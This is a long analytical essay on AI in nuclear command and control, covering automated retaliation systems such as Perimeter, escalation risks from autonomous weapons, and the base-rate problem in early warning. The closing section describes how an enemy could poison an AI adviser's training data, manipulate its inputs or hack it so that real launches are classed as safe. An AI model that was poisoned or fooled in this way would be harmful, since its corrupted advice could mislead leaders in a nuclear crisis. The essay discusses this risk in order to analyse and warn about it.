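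Kahn also considered using such a machine against lesser offenses. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and a computer would blow up the world if it detected one. He predicted that the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own list, and that the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

Kahn's third device, the "Homicide Pact Machine", would automatically destroy only the enemy, who would presumably do the same in return. He thought it had milder forms of many of the same drawbacks. He considered it dangerous because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

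### What the Soviet Union built

Soviet leaders came closest to automating nuclear retaliation, late in the Cold War, because they feared an American decapitation strike. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviets considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would have launched the surviving ICBMs if it could not contact the political leadership after a first strike. They seem to have rejected it in favor of Perimeter, which kept a human in the loop. Many writers use the two names interchangeably.

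Political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and Horowitz in his own article give accounts of Perimeter that fit together roughly like this:

1. Someone activates the system, presumably during a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect one, the system tries to contact the national leadership or the General Staff.
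4. If nobody answers, authority to launch passes to lower-ranking officers, in one account to an official in a protected bunker.
5. Rockets carrying transmitters send the launch order to the surviving forces.

The main dispute is about the fourth step. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay reposted by Reader Supported News, describes a system that would launch all remaining missiles once its sensors detected an attack, with no officer involved. Other accounts leave out the explosions and treat lost contact as the trigger. Horowitz writes that people also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. The version with an officer has better support, since it appears in RAND's work and in most of the accounts Horowitz reviewed.

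Perimeter may still be in use. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. Geist and Lohn cite Russian media reports that it uses some kind of AI, but the reports do not establish what the AI does.

A system like Perimeter could make its owner less hasty. A leader who trusts it to retaliate even if he dies can wait to see whether a warning is real. This reduces the pressure to launch under attack whether or not the enemy knows about the system, but the enemy must know about it to be deterred from a decapitation strike.

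Perimeter's design also makes some accidents less likely. A false radar warning would not trigger it, because it must detect explosions first, and it does nothing until someone switches it on. If the system in the earlier example were on for only two weeks a year, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 26,000. But that assumes mistakes are no more likely in a crisis than at other times. A single terrorist bomb in the capital could produce both an explosion and a loss of contact, and the officer in the bunker would have little independent information about what had happened.

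North Korea relies on advance orders for the same purpose. A 2022 law requires its forces to strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* reports that a new version of the constitution lets a commander appointed by Kim Jong Un order retaliation on delegated authority. Neither report mentions a machine, despite the word "automatically". Andrei Lankov, a historian quoted in The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, said the policy may not be new but called the 2026 attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership a "wake-up call" for North Korea.

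### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated response system based on AI. They feared that stealthy missiles and hypersonic cruise missiles, which might arrive six minutes after launch, would leave the president too little time to decide. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15.

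They first discussed other solutions. The United States could make its land-based missiles mobile so that more would survive an attack, strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or put missiles close to rivals to try to force them to negotiate. Their last option was a system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct forces to carry out the chosen one. They admitted that AI has often failed and that a program can't learn to fight a nuclear war by repetition, as it can learn to play Go.

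Their system would be riskier than Perimeter in one important respect. It would respond to incoming weapons before they landed, so a convincing false alarm could start a war. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. As most accounts describe it, Perimeter would not have fired, because there were no explosions to detect.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". In a follow-up, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther wrote that the response had been mostly critical and that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers.

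Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, answered critics with a more detailed design. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and, during an attack, remind the president which of these responses fitted best. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorize the chosen response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary it was on. Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general AI and say comparisons with science fiction are misleading because their system would have only narrow functions.

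Presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin, so a real attack would be the first time they had to decide how to respond. Manual mode would let them practice in peacetime, which would help whether or not a computer was involved.

Automatic mode is harder to defend. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a human in the loop has to select and authorize specific targets. A human "on the loop" can only stop an action already under way. A president whose system was in automatic mode would be on the loop at best, and with six minutes' warning might not have time to intervene.

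Lowther and McGiffin would guard against false alarms by having several programs of different designs assess the same data, and calling in people if the programs disagreed. Suppose each of three programs wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong once in a billion cases. But if one error in ten comes from a shared cause, such as the same flaw in their training data, all three will be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. A shared flaw is plausible because developers, having no recordings of real nuclear attacks, would have to rely heavily on simulations.

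Requiring all three programs to agree also makes the system less reliable against real attacks. If each program detects 95 percent of attacks and their errors are unrelated, all three will detect only about 86 percent. For the rest, the decision goes back to people, who now have even less time than before.

An automated system also handles limited attacks poorly. A rival that knew Kahn's machine needed five explosions to trigger it could set off four without retaliation. If the threshold were one, a single accidental or unauthorized launch would end the world. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would choose a different response in advance for each kind of attack, but a rival could still do something nobody had planned for, and the closest stored scenario might call for a far larger response than the president would want.

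The United States also has safer ways to ensure it can retaliate. Its submarines are the most likely in the world to stay hidden, and they can fire after a first strike. Launching faster would save missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it would not stop the warheads already on their way. Lowther and McGiffin object that a strategy of absorbing the first strike means accepting many American deaths. Their own system could prevent those deaths only by deterring the attack, which secure submarines also do. There is still a danger that nobody who can give the order will survive, but the United States could reduce it with more survivable command posts and communications.

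### Would automated threats be more believable?

A state could use automation to get away with aggression as well as to deter a nuclear attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI could make offensive nuclear threats more effective.

Their reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows they must swerve to avoid a crash. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is normally hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. Programming a computer to carry out the threat could make it more believable, because the computer has no fear of dying.

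The article draws on experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz reported in *Delegating Destruction*. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO attacks his forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch a nuclear strike automatically if Russian warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

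Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should take part in the attack anyway. They registered their predictions in advance. The table shows the effect of automation in each sample.

| Sample | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking anyway | Expected chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
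| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed attacking when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it was not. Respondents in that version read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this statement from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect, and the difference in support among the public was then no longer statistically significant.

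The members of Parliament are the most interesting group but also the smallest, so each one read both versions, in random order. A nine-point difference among 117 people amounts to about ten people changing their minds. Oddly, automation made them less willing to fight but did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain about what a machine would do, or may have thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify.

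According to the August article, automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but both effects appeared only in the first experiment. The results support the weaker conclusion that automation might give an aggressor some extra leverage, at least in a hypothetical crisis involving Britain.

The scenario also removes one of the aggressor's biggest problems, which is convincing rivals that the system is on. Participants learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing or had a hidden way to turn the system off. He would need an off switch to stop a mistaken launch, but if he keeps one, his rivals may bet that he will use it. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the threat needs only to be somewhat believable, but acknowledge that doubt could weaken it. They do not recommend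 that any state build such a system.

Kahn's objection to his list of forbidden acts applies here too. If Russia gained from automating a threat over Estonia, NATO countries might do the same. Two systems with incompatible rules could then start a war that neither side wanted.

### Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo without a crew

Unlike Perimeter, which concerns the order to retaliate, Poseidon is a delivery system. This nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone, also known as Status-6, became public in November 2015, when Russian television showed a supposedly secret briefing slide. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate.

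A submarine would launch the drone, which would cross an ocean and destroy targets on the American coast. Missile defenses could not stop it because it travels under water. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably intended it as a last resort for retaliating after an American first strike. The drone has to steer itself because communicating with it under water is difficult, but people would still have to launch it, so it would not start a nuclear war on its own.

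Poseidon would be a poor weapon for a disarming strike because it cannot reach inland silos and, at about 100 kilometers per hour, would take roughly four days to cover its reported range of 10,000 kilometers. In Ellsberg's model, it raises the loss the United States would suffer from striking first without giving Russia much more reason to strike first. By that measure it should make deterrence more stable, but only slightly, because Russia already has missile submarines that can retaliate.

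Another danger is that governments might agree to stop fighting while Russia's Poseidon torpedo was still days from its target. Unless Russia has found a reliable way to recall it, the torpedo could destroy a city after the war had ended. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch, but its flight lasts only about half an hour.

Rivals may also misunderstand the purpose of Status-6. Some Western observers took it for a "cobalt bomb", a weapon designed to spread extreme radioactive contamination, like the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*. Geist and Lohn cite this misreading as an example of how a state can mistake its rival's retaliatory force for something more threatening.

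Russia has tested Poseidon but had not put it on combat duty by late 2026. In October 2025, Putin announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time. In July 2026, he said the project was in its final stage, according to Petrov (2026) of the Russian news service Vesti. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, went to sea for the first time on August 17, as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. It had been due to enter service in 2020 and can reportedly carry six of the drones. Russian experts expect the first combat patrols before 2030, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026).

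### Why keep a crew on a nuclear bomber?

The United States has been more cautious with its new bomber, the B-21. The Air Force designed it so it could eventually fly without a crew, but planned to keep people aboard for nuclear missions. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a pilot in the loop, especially for those missions.

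Without pilots who need rest, an uncrewed bomber could stay in the air longer during a crisis, and commanders could risk it more freely. But it would need either a communication link, which an enemy could jam or try to take over, or enough autonomy to operate without one. A crew can still fly the aircraft home if the link fails, and can question an order that makes no sense. The B-21 bomber is slow enough to be recalled before it strikes, so losing contact with an uncrewed version would be especially dangerous.

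Even with a crew aboard, people may not stay in control to the end. Lowther and McGiffin describe a system on early B-52 bombers, informally called the dead man's switch, that could detonate the nuclear weapons if the aircraft fell below a preset altitude, even if enemy defenses had incapacitated the crew.

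## Could autonomous weapons turn a conventional war into a nuclear one?

Governments are much keener to automate conventional weapons than nuclear ones. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human help. Armed forces want such weapons because they react faster than people, keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and may be cheap enough to send out in swarms of hundreds. But they could also make a conventional war between nuclear-armed states more likely to turn nuclear, by fighting faster than leaders can follow, damaging systems that the enemy's nuclear forces need, or acting in ways that neither side can interpret.

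### How a conventional war could escalate

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), RAND researcher Burgess Laird warns that a state facing very fast weapons in a crisis may fear a sudden, crippling attack and decide to attack first. Once the war has started, fear of losing within hours could push the state to escalate, perhaps to nuclear weapons.

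Leaders would also have less time to negotiate. Suppose a government needs six hours to find out what happened in a clash, agree on a response and get a message to its enemy. If serious clashes happen every 12 hours, the government can respond to each one before the next. If they happen every hour, there will be about five more before the first message arrives. Military planners often want to act faster than an enemy can decide. Laird points out that doing this to Iraq or Serbia is very different from doing it to a nuclear-armed state, whose leaders need time to keep control of events.

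Automation can also give leaders more time. For instance, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that it could make military communications harder to disrupt. A government that expects to stay in contact with its forces has less reason to act early.

Even in a slow conventional war, attacks could damage nuclear forces by accident, because they share radars and command posts with conventional forces. Laird imagines NATO trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic region in about 2030. NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. Moscow may take this for the start of a campaign against its nuclear arsenal, which relies on the same networks, and consider using nuclear weapons while it still can. Laird thinks autonomous weapons could reinforce Russia's fear of American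 precision weapons.

An attack on these radars should look less alarming if ordinary wars often include such attacks. Suppose Russian leaders think there is a 1 percent chance that NATO is planning a disarming strike, which would certainly begin with attacks on the radars. If half of all conventional campaigns would also hit the radars, losing them should raise the leaders' estimate to only 2 percent. If one campaign in 20 would, the estimate should rise to 17 percent. Cheap swarms might make such attacks routine and therefore less alarming, but Russia would still lose radars that it needs to detect a nuclear attack.

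It may also be unclear whether anyone meant an attack to happen. If an autonomous weapon sinks a ship, someone may have ordered the attack, the software may have malfunctioned, or the weapon may have followed its instructions in a situation its designers had not imagined. Even the government that owns the weapon may not know which. If that government calls the sinking an accident, its rival has little reason to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same.

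Autonomous weapons may also misinterpret human actions. A commander may scale back operations to make room for talks, but Laird warns that a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack.

### RAND's wargame

A RAND team led by Yuna Huh Wong explored these dangers in a wargame (*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong and colleagues, 2020), an exercise in which people play out an invented conflict. In the scenario, China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance its power, and all four have autonomous weapons and AI. Wong says in an interview (*The Serious Side of Gaming*, 2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

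Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A rival can't see a software setting, so this signal works only if the rival hears about it and believes it. China gave many battlefield decisions to AI but kept many people aboard its ships and submarines. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at risk instead. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale, so the game had to rely on how people imagined the machines would behave.

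The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, gives a detailed account of the moves. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then set their ships' missile defenses to fully autonomous and held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, while China only watched. On its AI's instructions, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans were baffled, and the blockade failed.

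China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew with some damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

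RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa account gives little support for this. The baffling blockade was not a fast move, and people deliberately sank the submarine after tolerating several provocations. Misunderstanding and the perceived low stakes of attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft explain the sequence at least as well as speed does. Wong describes the result more broadly in her interview, saying that the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

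Like RAND's 2017 workshops, a single game can show how a crisis could escalate but not how likely that is. Even if only one such game in 20 escalated, the first one played would have a 5 percent chance of doing so. The players might also have escalated without any AI, and testing that would require many games of the same crisis with and without it. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on randomized crisis games played in 2023, in which human decisions remained central. Other researchers have had language models play instead, as in *Human vs. Machine* (2024).

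### Is it easier to lose a drone than a crew?

Wong had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but she recalled that "it was a different game" after the first human deaths.

In March 2023, a Russian fighter harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller. The United States lost the drone and protested but did not retaliate militarily. It might well have reacted more strongly if a pilot had died.

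Governments may be less careful around uncrewed aircraft for the same reason. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, points out that the Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone, behavior that would have violated the US-Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Commanders may attack drones much more often than crewed targets if doing so seems safe. Suppose an attack on a crewed ship leads to serious escalation one time in five, and an attack on an uncrewed ship one time in 25. If commanders attack uncrewed ships ten times as often, those attacks will cause twice as many serious escalations. In RAND's game, China's attacks on uncrewed targets led the allies to sink the submarine. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its people at risk shows that it is serious.

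*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation, uses a mathematical model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also finds that robotic weapons made no significant difference to the Russian public's support for a military intervention, which is some evidence against the idea that people support wars more readily when machines do the fighting.

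### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with smuggled drones in Operation Spiderweb, a rare case of conventional weapons destroying part of a major power's nuclear forces. According to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, Ukraine's security service said it had launched 117 drones and hit at least five airfields. Russia's defense ministry acknowledged damage to aircraft in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions and said it had repelled attacks in three other regions.

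The table combines counts collected by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, with the American figures in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025).

| Who counted | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 aircraft lost |
| DeepState, Ukrainian analysts using the service's video | 25 attacked |
| CyberBoroshno, Ukrainian analysts | 22 or 23 hit, including 19 bombers |
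| American officials | About 20 hit, 10 or 11 destroyed |
| Emil Kastehelmi, Black Bird Group | 11 destroyed, up to 8 more damaged |

The best-supported figure is 11 bombers destroyed. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) also gives this figure. Seven were Tu-95MS heavy bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, and four were smaller Tu-22M3s. Two days after the attack, OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, could confirm that 12 bombers were destroyed or damaged. It estimated that they made up nearly 10 percent of the strike potential of Russia's long-range aviation.

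OSW described the drones as AI-guided and said they took off autonomously from container trucks, calling the attack the first mass use of such weapons. But Janes, a defense intelligence company, identifies them as FPV drones, which a pilot normally steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's security service said that operators and software shared the work, and that software took over when some drones lost their signal. AI may have helped more drones reach their targets, but people had planned the operation over many months, so this was not a case of weapons acting faster than commanders could control them.

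Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones. Its published doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on critical sites would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond, but its land-based missiles and submarines could still have responded after the loss of 11 bombers. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) concludes that attacks like this one will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russia's nuclear doctrine has always focused on the United States.

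One attack is weak evidence for that conclusion, and this one was unusually easy to interpret. The bombers were already taking part in the conventional war. OSW writes that those at the Olenya base were flying missions against Ukraine, and Janes describes video of a drone passing under a Kh-101, a conventional cruise missile, on a bomber's wing. Moscow therefore had an obvious non-nuclear explanation for the attack. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been preparing a nuclear disarming strike. If American drones had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether such a strike would follow.

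*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that new weapons have not contributed to nuclear escalation in Ukraine so far. One explanation it offers is the stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear rivals who both fear nuclear war feel freer to hurt each other in smaller ways. But it also notes that the Biden administration was seriously worried in the fall of 2022 that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons. The risk may therefore not always have been low, even though the war has stayed conventional.

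### Did India attack Pakistan's nuclear infrastructure?

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He adds that India "launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan." He doesn't name the target or cite a source, and the public record supports only part of the claim.

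The fighting between India and Pakistan lasted from May 7 to May 10, 2025. On the last day, Indian missiles struck several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan, close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Another was Mushaf, near the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts suspect that Pakistan may store nuclear weapons. A rumor spread that India had hit the hills. A senior Indian air force officer denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Reports that Pakistan had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons caused alarm, but its defense minister denied that one was planned. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on May 10.

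The claim that India hit bases close to nuclear-related sites is fair, but there is no good public evidence that it attacked or damaged the nuclear forces themselves. The claim about autonomous weapons is weaker. India used loitering munitions, which are drones that can circle until they find a target such as a radar. But it attacked the air bases mainly with missiles aimed at fixed locations, and such missiles do not need AI to find their targets.

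Pakistan's restraint is in one way more reassuring than Russia's, because Pakistan was facing a nuclear-armed enemy whose missiles could arrive within minutes. Both cases show that a conventional attack on or near nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear war, but they don't show that the risk is small. Even if half of such attacks led to nuclear use, there would be a one-in-four chance that two in a row would not. The attackers also presumably avoided the targets they thought most likely to provoke a nuclear response. We can learn little from either case about a war in which machines make decisions faster than leaders can follow.

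### Could an outsider provoke a nuclear war?

Pakistani commanders could check the Kirana Hills rumor by contacting their own people at the site. A false report about what India was about to do would have been much harder to check.

Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that outsiders could exploit this problem to provoke a war between two nuclear-armed states, known as a catalytic nuclear war. During the Cold War, the main worry was that a small nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into war. Johnson thinks digital technology is making it easier for terrorists and other outsiders to provoke such a war instead of getting a nuclear weapon of their own.

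*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (2021) describes two ways a group could provoke a nuclear war. It could use AI to help hack the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, or it could spread convincing false information during a crisis. Leaders under time pressure might then react before anyone had checked the facts.

His main example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defense ministry then said the story was fictitious. The incident shows that a senior official can fall for a crude fake, but it led only to a veiled threat.

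A fake could start a war only if leaders believed it, failed to check it in time, and took a military step, and the other side answered with force. If each of these four things had a one-in-ten chance of happening, a single fake would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a war. AI makes it easy to keep trying, and 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since leaders who had already caught several fakes would probably trust the next one less. But they might also dismiss a genuine message, such as an enemy's offer to stop fighting.

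Horowitz replies that many stories about AI and nuclear escalation assume that governments will act against their own interests. Militaries test their systems rigorously and want full control over weapons of mass destruction, and leaders do not like to limit their own options when deciding whether to escalate. He also points out that nuclear war plans already cover cases in which a conventional war has gone badly. Governments have therefore thought about how to make stressful decisions at short notice, and even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

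This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will start a nuclear war by itself, but it is less reassuring about leaders choosing to escalate. A state may plan to use nuclear weapons if it is losing a conventional war, and a faster defeat would force its leaders to decide sooner. Horowitz also makes an exception for states whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a purely conventional attack could put their nuclear forces at risk. In Laird's Kaliningrad example, Moscow could conclude that a disarming strike had begun even if NATO kept perfect control of every weapon it used.

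## What happens when AI warns and advises those who decide?

A president who decides alone whether to use nuclear weapons still depends on other people for information. AI can influence both the summary of what satellites and radars have detected and the options that planners draw up for the president.

### From the sensor to the president

In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. Crews at warning centers judge whether the signals mean an attack. Officers then brief the president, who chooses a response or decides to wait, and the military transmits any order to the forces.

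| Step | What AI does or could do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Pick out and track missiles | Semi-automated systems in use |
| Judging the warning | Compare sensors, flag malfunctions | Possible part of NC3 modernization |
| Following the wider crisis | Identify targets, sort intelligence | In use in conventional war |
| Preparing options | Help with planning and analysis | Extent of nuclear use secret |
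| Deciding to launch | Nothing, by stated policy | Most nuclear-armed states promise human control |

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools, and that AI could improve how they process, check and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before anyone has the safeguards to manage it.

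Governments have been clearest about the last row. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Those statements don't cover the earlier rows. In his conference slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025), the security researcher Herbert Lin asked what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT. The president would still make the decision, but using only information that a machine had selected.

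AI outside the nuclear system can also affect nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* gives the examples of Project Maven's image recognition and of language models that help staff analyze a mission. If such a program mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for missile launchers, the error may reach the president in an intelligence briefing, with no sign that software produced it.

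### Petrov's judgment in 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites signaled an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors what the alarm meant. He called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defense research center, the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile in flight.

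Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. His reasons came from outside the satellite data, so a program trained only on such data could not have used them.

Petrov may have saved the world, as people sometimes say, but he did not have the authority to launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. He also had good reason to be skeptical, because he knew that the equipment was unproven. An officer would find it harder to overrule a system that had been right for 20 years.

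### Why most alarms would be false

Warning software has to recognize a large nuclear attack, which has never happened. Missile tests and space launches provide data on single launches, but simulations of a large attack include only the tricks and accidents that their designers thought of. Geist and Lohn point out that the same lack of real data limits human officers.

Even an extremely accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a program decides once a minute whether an attack is under way, which makes about 526,000 decisions a year. It wrongly reports an attack once in a million decisions and detects 99 percent of real attacks. Suppose also that the chance of an attack in a quiet year is 1 in 1,000. The program will then produce about 0.53 false alarms a year and 0.00099 real ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

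0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.53) ≈ 0.2%

More than 99 percent of the detector's alarms are false, although it raises an alarm only about once every two years. The table shows how this changes with a better detector, or in a crisis week when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100.

| Situation | False alarms per decision | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 1 in a million | 0.2% |
| Quiet year | 1 in 100 million | 16% |
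| Crisis week | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Crisis week | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Officers should almost certainly dismiss an alarm in a quiet year, but the same signal from the same software is as likely as not to be real in a crisis. That likelihood depends heavily on how probable an attack was thought to be before the alarm, which no sensor can measure.

In Ellsberg's model, a government strikes first when it thinks the probability of an enemy attack is above a certain threshold. Suppose two governments each put that probability at 50 percent. One with secure forces and a threshold of 90 percent would wait. One that thought it could disarm its rival, and so had a threshold of 30 percent, would strike. Better warning software therefore helps most when forces are also secure.

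A second sensor helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose ground radar confirms 95 percent of real attacks but only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. In the quiet year with the less accurate detector, an alarm that both report has a 64 percent chance of being real. If the two systems share a weakness, so that radar confirms one false alarm in 100, the chance drops to 15 percent. Using the same AI model to interpret both sensors could create such a weakness.

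### Could better warning give leaders more time?

Geist and Lohn also make the case for AI in early warning. More reliable warning would make launch under attack less dangerous, because leaders would be less likely to respond to a false alarm.

Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. A missile from a submarine may arrive in about 15 minutes. If staff take six minutes to compare satellite and radar reports and software takes one, the president gains five minutes. But a military could use those five minutes to make launch under attack more practical, which would leave the president under as much pressure as before.

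AI might help more by watching for preparations in the days before an attack. A state planning a large strike would probably send more submarines to sea and move its leaders to safety. If software that monitors a rival's bases finds nothing unusual, officers have another reason to doubt a sudden alarm, much as Petrov doubted a warning that showed only five missiles. However, a rival could still launch a surprise attack by keeping its forces in their peacetime routine.

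Geist and Lohn imagine a virtuous circle in which better intelligence makes secret preparations harder, allies need less reassurance, and the United States can reduce its arsenal. They say this would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, benign intentions, and justified confidence in the technology. A state that thought it could predict its rival's reactions might also take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

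### RAND's trusted adviser

In 2018, Geist and Lohn warned that commanders might come to trust an AI's advice on escalation because of its success at easier tasks.

Geist and Lohn pointed out that Americans already let software choose their driving routes, arrange their meetings and answer simple emails. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at Go, and DeepMind was working on AI to play the war-themed computer game StarCraft. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would play parts of military wargames better than people. Commanders would then probably treat its advice as at least equal to a human adviser's. Some workshop participants could not imagine leaders giving AI advice that much weight, while others could, and the difference seemed to be generational.

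An enemy could corrupt such an adviser with poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, the same methods that work against launcher-hunting software. If the enemy always moved its bombers before a harmless exercise, for instance, the AI might learn to ignore bomber movements. The enemy could also release public statements in an order chosen to mislead the AI, or hack the system and alter its input data, its advice or the display that shows the advice.

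Geist and Lohn give the example of an enemy that thinks it has found a launch pattern the AI will classify as safe while the missiles are in flight. Testing helps only against tricks the testers can imagine.

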